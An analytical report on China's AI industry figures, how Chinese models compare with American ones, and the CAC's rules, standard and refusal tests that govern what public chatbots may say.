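The State Council's first target was a core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020. Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020) reports that vice-minister Wang Zhijun put the industry at 51 billion yuan by the end of 2019. Another vice-minister gave 77 billion yuan for the first half of 2020 alone, according to China Daily's *China at the forefront of AI adoption* (2020). If the second half matched the first, the 2020 total was about 154 billion, just over the target. CAICT, however, put the AI industry at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, about double the target and up 15.1 percent from 2019, as Xinhua (2021) reported. That growth rate implies about 263 billion for 2019, five times Wang's figure.

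China's core AI industry passed the later targets easily. In June 2022, the industry minister said its value had exceeded 400 billion yuan, the goal for 2025, in a speech reported in Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). The total for 2025 was more than 1.2 trillion yuan, three times that year's target and above the target for 2030. The latest figure, given by an MIIT official in December 2026, is also "more than 1.2 trillion", so it probably repeats the 2025 total.

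Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. CAICT says that the industry passed 900 billion yuan in 2024, but an MIIT-affiliated think tank cited a ministry figure of more than 900 billion yuan as of September 2025. The ministry said in 2025 that the number of AI companies had grown from just over 1,400 to more than 5,000 in five years, but Wang had counted over 2,600 at the end of 2019.

The likely reason is that no standard definition of the AI sector existed. In August 2026, nine years after the State Council set its targets, CAICT was still leading the drafting of standards for defining the sector and identifying AI companies. Chinese statisticians had presented their own proposal, *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Core Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2026), at a conference in Malta that June. It covers computing services, data services, algorithms and models,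 and "intelligent terminals". Some industries would count in full, while companies in other industries would be included if they did AI work. The statisticians had so far made trial calculations for provinces.

Including terminals could greatly change the total. Chinese companies shipped more than 100 million of them, including AI-powered phones and computers, in the first half of 2026. If the average price were 2,000 yuan, six months of sales would come to 200 billion yuan, a sixth of what officials now report for the whole industry.

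The table below breaks down the 2025 total. The first two columns of figures come from CAICT, and the other two are calculated from them using a total of 1.2 trillion yuan.

| Part of the industry | Share in 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Size (billion yuan) | Share of the industry's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 55% | 22% | 660 | 35% |
| Infrastructure | 38% | 59% | 456 | 49% |
| Models and frameworks | 7% | 189% | 84 | 16% |

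Infrastructure accounted for about half of the growth. A company that fills a data centre with Nvidia chips and rents them out would raise this part of the total, even though the hardest technology involved is American. Models, where Chinese companies compete most directly with American ones, make up only 7 percent. Open-weight models add less than their quality would suggest, because anyone can download them for free. Progress toward a yuan target can therefore come from imported technology and barely reflect the work that best shows China's own technical ability.

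### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Direct comparisons of models are a better test. The strongest Chinese model in late 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. When it came out, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its combined index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, noted that no open-weight model had scored so high relative to the leading models before. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much to use as Opus 5.5.

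American companies released stronger models soon afterwards. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores to calculate that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that the top open-weight model in the field, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had reported a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.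 Even with this lag, Epoch's researchers found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

Kimi may trail by more than three months, because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises the scores. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones. The lag also changes with each release. Epoch AI put the general gap at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

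By these measures, China is a close second overall and first in open-weight models. This meets the 2017 plan's 2025 goal of having some Chinese technologies lead the world, but falls short of its 2030 goal, which is a little over three years away.

### How much the plan caused

Most of the companies behind these results have little to do with the plan's original design. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek did not exist when MOST chose four companies to build its national platforms in 2017.

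DeepSeek is the hardest company to credit to the plan. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had built, and at first took no outside investment. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips for its own research before the American controls began. State funds could have given DeepSeek money but not advanced chips, and Liang said in a 2024 interview that its problem was the ban on those chips and had never been money.

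Z.ai, by contrast, came out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University, a leading public university, and several local governments' funds have invested in it. Moonshot's founder studied at Tsinghua, and Alibaba became one of the company's large investors. Public universities and established technology companies helped both firms, but both kinds of institution were already strong before 2017.

The output figures have the same difficulty. In early 2023 another research body under MIIT forecast that the core industry's output would pass 600 billion yuan in 2026. The plan had been in force for more than five years, so the forecast already reflected its effects. Output reached twice that in 2025. Looser counting may explain part of the difference, but the worldwide boom that followed ChatGPT, which the State Council had not planned for, was more likely the main cause.

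The state probably made more difference to infrastructure than to models. Local governments, state banks and state-owned telephone companies pay for many of the data centres, and government funds invested in AI in provinces that private investors had ignored. The plan may also have helped through new AI degrees. The first students graduated in 2023, the year DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded, but no one has shown how many joined such companies or what they contributed.

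Official support sometimes came after the success it was supposed to produce. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and became famous worldwide within days. In February, Xi Jinping invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and other entrepreneurs to a meeting in Beijing.

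## How the state controls what AI systems say

Before Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must test its model against a national standard and file the service with the CAC. The standard covers the text the model learned from, the answers it gives and the questions it declines. The CAC began building this system in 2022, mostly through regulations it wrote with other ministries. The rules affect a large audience, as more than 700 million people in China used generative AI by June 2026, mostly to get answers to questions, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026).

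### Recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis

The CAC's first rules on algorithms took effect in March 2022. They cover software that decides what people see, such as news feeds, search rankings and video recommendations. Some protect consumers. The Chinese law firm Han Kun notes in its overview of the AI rules that users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations and that sellers may not use a customer's habits to charge an unreasonable price.

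The 2022 rules also created a registry, which later became part of the system for regulating chatbots. A company must file its algorithm and complete a security assessment if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase comes from a 2018 regulation on forums, chat groups, live streams and other places where people can air opinions or organise. Regulators also apply it to general-purpose chatbots.

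In January 2023 a second set of rules came into force, covering "deep synthesis", the regulators' term for using AI to generate or alter text, voices, music, images and virtual people. The CAC signed the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so China had adopted binding rules that covered chatbots before the chatbot boom began. Companies must review what users type and what the software produces. They and the firms that supply their technology must also file their algorithms.

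### The Interim Measures

China's main rules for chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other central government bodies issued them in July 2023, after softening a draft from that April, and they took effect on 15 August.

Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It bans content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans "fake and harmful information" and the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity. The rest of the article covers matters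 that concern regulators in many countries, such as discrimination, copyright and privacy.

Some of these bans depend on the effect of a statement, whether or not it is true. An accurate account of the 1989 massacre could harm the nation's image, and an accurate report about a failing bank could undermine social stability. The Measures require companies to make training data and answers more accurate, but they do not make accuracy a defence.

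Article 9 makes a chatbot company responsible as the *producer* of the content, so it is liable for its software's answers as if it had written them. This is stricter than the position of a social network like Weibo, which has to deal with what its users write. Under Article 14, a company that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report it to regulators. The company must also report users who use the chatbot for illegal activities. Inspectors can require it to explain where the training data came from and how workers labelled it.

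Article 17 requires services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. It does not specify what the assessment should test or what result is good enough.

The Measures set no fines of their own. Article 21 refers regulators to the penalties in existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can warn a company, criticise it publicly or give it a deadline to fix the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Police and prosecutors can act if someone has broken public security law or committed a crime.

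Article 2 of the Measures contains a large exemption for companies, universities and other institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train and study a model that has no political limits, and a steelmaker can use one in its mills without filing it. A company that serves only foreign customers also appears to be exempt. The Measures do not mention open weights, but they define a provider as whoever uses the technology to offer a service, so a start-up that builds a public chatbot on another company's downloaded model takes on these duties itself.

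The rules also apply to foreign chatbots that people in mainland China can use. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the CAC to have other agencies take "technical measures" against it. In practice this means blocking the service, as the Great Firewall already does with foreign websites.

### Labels, larger fines and companion chatbots

Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Viewers can see some of the labels, while others are hidden in the file's metadata. The metadata must identify the company whose software made the file, and social media platforms must check for it when someone uploads the file. The labels help people spot fakes, and also make it easier for the authorities to trace a forbidden image back to the service that produced it.

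The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The law mentions AI for the first time, in an article that provides for state support for algorithms, training data and computing power, and for ethical norms, risk monitoring and security supervision. The new penalties probably matter more to chatbot companies than this article does. Under the old law, a company that failed to stop the spread of banned information faced a fine of at most 500,000 yuan. The maximum is now 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, in the most serious cases. The higher fines can apply to chatbot companies because the Interim Measures rely on this law for penalties. Even the new maximum is small for a company like ByteDance, and the state's power to close an app is a greater threat to it.

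The newest rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual friends. Tools for customer service, question answering, work and study are exempt if they involve no such interaction (Hong Kong China News Agency, *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法*, 2026).

Most of the new rules on AI companions concern the user's wellbeing. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and the elderly. Companies may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners, and they may not encourage self-harm or manipulate users' emotions to push them into bad decisions. The state-run Economic Information Daily reports that the list of banned activities begins with endangering national security, inciting subversion and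 inciting separatism, and mentions self-harm later. Like the 2017 plan, the rules encourage companion apps for the elderly, but they add political limits.

A company with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must submit a security assessment to the provincial branch of the CAC, according to Zhang and Cai (2026) in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*.

### The national standard

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, provided the test companies needed to run the assessment in Article 17. A revised version became a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and took effect on 1 November 2025.

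The T in the standard's number, GB/T 45654—2025, marks it as recommended, so departing from it is not in itself illegal. However, its introduction lists filing, testing and evaluation among its uses, and a company that needs the CAC's approval has a strong reason to follow it. The organisations that drafted it include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Even so, CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) finds it unclear how far companies will follow such standards as they rush to release new models.

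The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of the core socialist values and closely follow the bans in Article 4. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

The main text sets two pass marks: no more than 5 percent bad material in any source of training data, and at least 90 percent acceptable answers. The other numbers are in an appendix, marked "for reference", that explains how to carry out the assessment. The 2024 document had these numbers in its main text, so the drafters have made them formally less binding. An assessor who uses the appendix must still fail a company on any item where it misses a required mark.

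### Choosing and cleaning the training text

Before a company collects text from websites to train a chatbot for the Chinese public, it must check a random sample from each site for illegal or "unhealthy" material, meaning anything in the first four groups of risks. If such material makes up more than 5 percent of a site's content, the company may not collect from that site.

The standard does not fix the size of this sample. If the start-up checks 1,000 pages from each site, it might find 12 bad pages in an online encyclopedia (1.2 percent), 45 in a discussion forum (4.5 percent) and 80 on a Chinese-language news site based abroad (8 percent). The encyclopedia and the forum pass because they are under the 5 percent limit. The start-up has to leave out the whole news site, including the 920 sampled pages that had nothing wrong with them. It then collects text from the other two sites and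 tests each again with the same limit.

Next the start-up has to filter all the text it has collected, using keywords, software that classifies text, and human checks. The appendix sets two tests of the result:

- People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 percent must be clean. The start-up can therefore have at most 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000.
- Software scans at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent must be clean. With 200 million documents, the software would have to scan 20 million and could flag at most 400,000.

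The forum passed the test for sources with 4.5 percent bad pages, but its text would fail both of these tests without filtering.

The software test is probably easier to pass. The standard does not prohibit the company from using the same keywords to clean the data and then to check it, and a check done that way will find little that the cleaning missed. The human readers are more likely to catch a banned idea expressed in unusual words, but they read only 4,000 items, a tiny part of a modern training set.

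The 2024 document prohibited training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws and policies. Read literally, this ruled out many foreign websites regardless of their content. The 2025 standard has no such clause. It lets companies use foreign text as long as they combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, but it does not specify a ratio.

The start-up then hires people to write and label examples for further training, and they have to be taught the law and pass an exam. The safety examples should cover all 31 risks, and a reviewer has to approve each one. Spot checks are enough for ordinary examples, which teach the model to do useful tasks. During training, the safety of the answers has to be one of the main measures of the model's quality.

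### The keyword list and the question bank

The start-up also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks to core socialist values and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500 keywords, so the company decides how to fill at least three quarters of the list. It should update the list at least once a week.

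The standard comes with no official list of dangerous names, dates and phrases, so the company has to guess which ones are dangerous at any given time, as social media platforms do.

To test the model's answers, the start-up writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and every language and type of content that the service offers. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political, social or discriminatory risks in the first two groups, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 questions, and the start-up can choose the subjects of the rest. The start-up should update the bank every month.

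Assessors read the model's answers to at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions. They also use software to judge its answers to at least 1,000 questions. In each test, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, so the start-up's model fails if it gives more than 100 bad answers out of 1,000.

The 10 percent limit is less generous than it may seem, because the questions deliberately cover difficult ground. The scoring is also crude, because a sentence that defames a private citizen counts the same as a call to overthrow the Party. If the bank of 2,000 questions contained the minimum of 50 on subversion, a random draw of 1,000 would include about 25. A model could get all 25 wrong and lose only 2.5 percentage points. A company would be unwise to rely on this, because Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires it to correct every illegal answer it discovers, whatever the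 model scored before launch.

The standard defines "model-generated content" as what the model itself produces, before any other processing. Deleting bad answers with a filter in the app should therefore not count towards the 90 percent, so the company has to train the model to avoid them.

### Refusing enough, but not too much

The standard's main text requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal and unhealthy content, and to answer all others. This is meant to prevent a chatbot from avoiding nearly all forbidden statements by refusing every question that mentions China.

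To test this, the company writes two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model has to refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other contains questions it has to answer, with at least 20 each on China's political system, beliefs, national image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of the permitted ones.

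With 300 questions from each bank, the model has to refuse at least 285 forbidden questions and may refuse at most 15 permitted ones. Suppose the start-up trains three versions of its model that differ in how readily they refuse:

| Version | Forbidden questions refused | Permitted questions refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 264 of 300 (88%) | 3 of 300 (1%) | Fails, because it refuses too few forbidden questions |
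| Middle | 288 of 300 (96%) | 12 of 300 (4%) | Passes |
| Strict | 297 of 300 (99%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | Fails, because it refuses too many permitted questions |

Making the model more cautious usually raises its refusal rate on both kinds of question, which is why the strict version fails. To pass, the start-up has to make the model better at telling the two kinds apart. The test thus includes the trade-off between control and usefulness, with the same 5 percent tolerance for errors in each direction.

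Companies that do not want to repeat the assessment also have reason to aim for error rates well below 5 percent on both tests. A model that refuses exactly 95 percent of all possible forbidden questions has only a slightly better than even chance of refusing at least 285 in a random sample of 300. If it also wrongly refuses exactly 5 percent of permitted questions, its chance of passing both tests is about one in three. A model that refuses 97 percent of all possible forbidden questions has about a 98 percent chance of passing the first test.

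The company writes the questions, which weakens the test. It can put "How does the National People's Congress elect the president?" in the permitted bank and a request for a leaflet calling for the Party's overthrow in the forbidden one. A factual question about the Tiananmen protests is harder to place. It is neither extreme nor an obvious attempt to obtain illegal content, so under the standard's wording the model should answer it, but an honest answer could count as harming the nation's image under Article 4. The company can leave the question out of both banks and train the model to refuse it without affecting the score.

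The 5 percent maximum therefore limits refusals only on the subjects a company chooses to test, and does not show how often Chinese chatbots refuse political questions in general. Pan and Xu put their own questions about Chinese politics to several models and found that some refused far more than 5 percent of them.

### From the assessment to the filing

Before launch, the start-up must also set up keyword filters and classifying software to screen what users type, and it must suspend service to people who keep entering banned material. The 2024 document set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the 2025 standard, each company sets its own limit and announces it. The company also needs enough monitoring staff for the size of its service, and they must keep up with changes in national policy.

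Models that run on a phone or laptop are harder to control, because the user may be offline and the company cannot watch the conversation. The 2025 standard, unlike its predecessor, covers them. The device must check the model's answers against a keyword list, update the list when it connects to the internet, and keep a log of safety problems that can be uploaded or exported.

The company can carry out the assessment itself or hire someone to do it. The 2024 document required a company's own report to be signed by its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of checking legality, though one person could fill more than one of these roles. The company could report failures if it explained them and, where its measures had fallen short, gave a plan to meet the requirement. Missing a pass mark therefore did not automatically prevent a company from filing,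 though officials could presumably still turn it down.

The company applies through the local office of the CAC. Officials use the company's report, but the *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that they were also putting large numbers of questions directly to companies' models. A service that completes this process receives a filing number and goes on a public list.

An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed goes through a simpler procedure, registration with the local office, so small companies do not have to test a model they did not build. Every public app must then display the name of its model and the filing or registration number, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

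In practice, filing works more like getting a licence than notifying the government. The CAC can act against a public service that has not filed, and Huawei's app store now checks for a filing number.

The table combines the CAC's latest totals with those in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 2024 figures are calculated from MLex's totals and yearly increases.

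| Date | Services that had completed filing | Apps that had registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first ten months of 2026, 497 services completed filing, more than in all of 2025. The process has not stopped companies from launching AI services, but it is harder to tell how many it has delayed or discouraged, because the totals leave out companies that failed, withdrew or never applied.

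Foreign companies have to file too. Apple's AI features were on the list by November 2026. The company added tablets and laptops to its filing that month, according to a headline on the same site as Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The first service the CAC described as human-like completed its filing in September or October.

### The 2026 enforcement campaign

In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase targeted models whose developers had not filed them, weak content filters, missing labels and data poisoning, which means planting material to distort what a model learns or says. By early July, officials and platforms had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, removed over 6 million items and taken down nine open-source data sets, the CAC announced in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作*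 (2026).

During this phase, officials in Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, checked the safety of companies' training text and told them to make their filters better at interpreting meaning. Z.ai built a system to detect when a user's intention changes over several messages. DeepSeek added software that looks for abnormal samples in its training data. The campaign therefore affected how companies build their models as well as what people post.

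The second phase targeted false information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation, and harm to minors. On 2 September the CAC announced that 5.61 million items had been removed and that it had acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The September figure must cover the second phase alone, because the first phase had already removed more than 6 million items. Together, the two phases therefore removed more than 11.6 million.

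These numbers do not show how much of the removed material was political. Neither announcement breaks the total down by type. The Chinese version of the September one, Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), describes seven kinds of violation and gives examples of each:

- vulgar AI remakes of classic novels such as *Journey to the West*
- false information, including fake disaster scenes and invented news stories
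- impersonation of public figures with swapped faces or voices
- violent, frightening or vulgar images
- content that harms minors
- AI software that runs fake accounts and posts comments in bulk
- apps and websites whose AI characters produce pornography

None of these is explicitly political, so it would be wrong to call the 5.61 million items political censorship. Some could still be political, most likely among the invented news stories, since officials decide what counts as false. The CAC may also have left political cases out of its examples, as WeChat does in its published rules.

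The published evidence therefore doesn't support any percentage. A breakdown also wouldn't show how much political control chatbots are under, because the campaign mostly counts things that people posted. When a chatbot declines to discuss 1989, there is no post to remove, so the refusal isn't counted.

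## How Beijing has shifted between growth and control

In April 2023 the CAC proposed chatbot rules that would have held companies to a standard of truth no language model could meet, but three months later the government settled for milder ones. The Carnegie Endowment, in its 2025 history of Chinese AI policy, explains this retreat as part of a cycle in which China's leaders tighten control over AI when they feel technologically strong, and loosen it and treat AI as a source of growth when they feel behind. In this account, a strong economy also encourages tighter control, because a government enjoying healthy growth can more safely burden its companies.

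### Four periods

From 2017 to early 2020, the Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy, the economy grew by about 6.5 percent a year, and few rules dealt with AI. Leaders thought China was still catching up. Chinese start-ups attracted 48 percent of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11 percent the year before and ahead of America's 38 percent. The State Council published its plan in July 2017, so it can account for only part of the increase. By the end of the period, the Party had begun to worry about news feeds and face-swap videos, but officials had done little about either.

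The CAC became the leading agency in the second period, from 2020 to late 2022. Economic growth fell to 2.3 percent in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and rebounded to 8.4 percent in 2021. Chinese companies such as SenseTime and Megvii dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States. The government then acted against the country's biggest technology companies. It stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute. It fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed its shares in the United States.

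The CAC wrote its rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis during the same years. Some provisions, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce. But writing the rules taught CAC staff what to ask of AI companies.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 shook the leadership's confidence. It came a month after the first American controls on advanced chips and around the time of street protests against the zero-COVID lockdowns. The economy grew only 3.1 percent in 2022, the second-lowest rate in at least forty years, before recovering to 5.4 percent in 2023. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure. In this third period, which lasted until early 2025, the leadership softened the chatbot rules, put off a general AI law and gave the NDRC a central role in AI policy alongside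 the CAC.

The fourth period began in January 2025 with the release of DeepSeek's R1 model. Chinese technology now looked strong but the economy looked weak, and venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. The Carnegie Endowment lists the period's lead agency as still to be determined and leaves open which way policy will go, though it sees early signs of control. Authorities in Zhejiang reportedly screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees handed in their passports. These measures protect technology and state secrets and have little to do with controlling chatbot content.

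The economic half of this account is weaker. Growth was high in the first period, when there were few rules, and the crackdown began in 2020, when growth was lowest. Leaders' view of China's technological position fits the first three periods better, but outsiders have to infer that view and may infer it from the policies it is meant to explain. A simpler explanation for the change in 2020, which the Carnegie Endowment itself mentions, is that the CAC had much more to regulate than in 2017, because algorithms were by then choosing the news, videos and shopping offers that hundreds of millions of people saw every day.

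### The April 2023 draft

The chatbot rules are the best test of the cycle account because both the draft and final versions are public. The CAC released the draft on 11 April 2023, about a month after Baidu opened Ernie Bot, its rival to ChatGPT, to invited users. In DigiChina's English translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), Article 4 required everything a service generated to be "true and accurate". Article 7 required companies to be able to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data.

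No developer could have complied with the draft. Training text includes novels, advertisements, mistaken forum posts and accounts that contradict each other, and nobody can check it all. Even with accurate text, a language model can combine several true statements into a false one, an error known as hallucination. Read literally, the draft put a company in breach if its chatbot got a date wrong. Every company would always have been in breach, so the CAC could have chosen which ones to punish.

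The Carnegie Endowment calls the pushback against the draft unprecedented. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly. Sun and Zeng compare the draft and final texts in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, and think several revisions came from comments by legal experts, research institutes tied to MIIT, and companies including Baidu, the phone maker Xiaomi, SenseTime and Megvii. The comment period closed on 10 May, the CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, and the central government issued it in July.

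| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public (Art. 2) | Only services to the public in mainland China (Art. 2) |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Companies take measures to make it more accurate and reliable, depending on the type of service (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Companies take measures to make it more so (Art. 7) |
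| Forbidden answers | Filter them, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat (Art. 15) | Stop them promptly, correct the model and report to regulators, with no fixed deadline for retraining (Art. 14) |
| Security assessment and filing | Every service offered to the public (Art. 6) | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Users' identity | Companies must collect real names (Art. 9) | No such clause |
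| Profiling users from what they type | Forbidden (Art. 11) | No such clause |
| Preventing overreliance and addiction | All users (Art. 10) | Minors (Art. 10) |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warnings, suspension or termination, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Warnings and suspension, with no fine (Art. 21) |
| Support for the industry | One article (Art. 3) | Three articles, covering innovation, applications, chips, computing power and public training data (Arts. 3, 5 and 6) |
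| Issued by | The CAC | The CAC and six other bodies, with the NDRC second |

*中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (Kawashima, 2025), a Japanese study of the two texts, describes the revision as a sharp turn towards innovation. That is a fair description of the changes to the duties on quality and business practice. The most important change was to the rules on output and training data, which had required companies to guarantee a result and now required them to make an effort to achieve it.

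Two of the other changes matter less than they seem to. The fine would have been at most about $14,000, which is trivial for Baidu, and both versions let regulators impose the heavier penalties in the Cybersecurity Law. The narrower filing requirement exempts few chatbots, since general-purpose ones still have to file.

The July revision relaxed the requirement that content be true but did not soften the political limits. Its list of forbidden content kept subversion, separatism and the overthrow of the socialist system, added harm to the nation's image and to national security, and dropped content that might upset "economic order". Companies remained liable as producers and now also had to report users who broke the law. The revision also added a power to have foreign services blocked.

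Observers disagreed about how much the revision would help. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argued in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* (2023) that the government was actively trying to strengthen the industry. Zhang's 2024 article, *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, went further, arguing that the rules do little to protect the Chinese public and matter mainly as signals that inform and coordinate the people who build the industry. ChinaTalk's *AI in Chains* warned that the July text and its accompanying technical requirements could stall development, despite any encouragement they contained. Many services have since completed filing, which counts against the warning as it applies to product launches.

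The episode supports the cycle account but also complicates it. The CAC wrote its strict draft five months after ChatGPT appeared, when, on that account, the leadership felt China was behind. The regulator evidently carried on as it had in 2022, and the loosening came after companies, scholars and other ministries gave their views. The balance of influence among agencies may therefore have shifted more in 2023 than the outlook of each agency.

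### The planners, the censors and the official doctrine

The NDRC's place as second signatory mattered because rank of this kind affects budgets and officials' careers. Sun and Zeng also note that the July text leaves the promotion of AI to bodies other than the CAC, such as MOST, MIIT and the NDRC. Article 16 divides supervision among eight departments, listing the CAC first and the NDRC second.

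The leadership also tried to give economic planners a say before regulators issue a rule. In what the Party calls consistency evaluations, officials must assess a new regulation's likely effect on the economy, particularly business confidence. In principle, this lets the NDRC object to a CAC rule on grounds the CAC would not raise itself.

The NDRC gained influence over nearly everything except content control, which the CAC kept, including the power to define what is forbidden. The order in which documents list the two agencies has also varied with the subject since then. The 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing lists the CAC ahead of the NDRC. In November 2026, a speaker from the NDRC announced the government's progress on a general AI law.

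In official doctrine, there is no trade-off between growth and control. Article 3 of the July text calls for "equal emphasis on development and security", and the Cybersecurity Law, as amended in 2025, covers both support for and supervision of AI in one article. Zou Xuegeng, a law professor, defended that article in the Party's *Guangming Daily* in September 2026. In *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, translated by Cowhig (2026), Zou argues that the law builds security into the whole process of innovation, treating AI neither simply as a risk to contain nor as a privileged field exempt from regulation.

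Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, made a sharper case for development in July 2023. The title of Zhang's analysis of the new chatbot rules included a saying often heard in Party circles, which the Carnegie Endowment translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The reasoning is presumably that a country without strong AI of its own will depend on foreign technology or be exposed to it, so a rule that slows Chinese companies can itself count as a security problem.

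The doctrine holds reasonably well for much of the AI industry. The filing rules exempt internal use, so the state can promote AI in factories without giving up any control over speech. The two aims conflict over public chatbots, and the doctrine does not tell officials how many errors to tolerate or how quickly companies must fix them. Supporters of tighter and looser rules can therefore both cite it. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks to ensure the technology's "healthy and orderly development", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Zhang had used much the same vocabulary to welcome looser rules.

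### Events since mid-2025

The Carnegie Endowment published its account in mid-2025, so later events are a fair test of it. By that account, control should have tightened if leaders felt confident after DeepSeek's success, unless the weak economy held them back.

Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in December that some officials were reluctant to regulate too much because they feared condemning China to "second-tier status" behind the United States. The report came eleven months after DeepSeek released R1. The same argument had prevailed in 2023.

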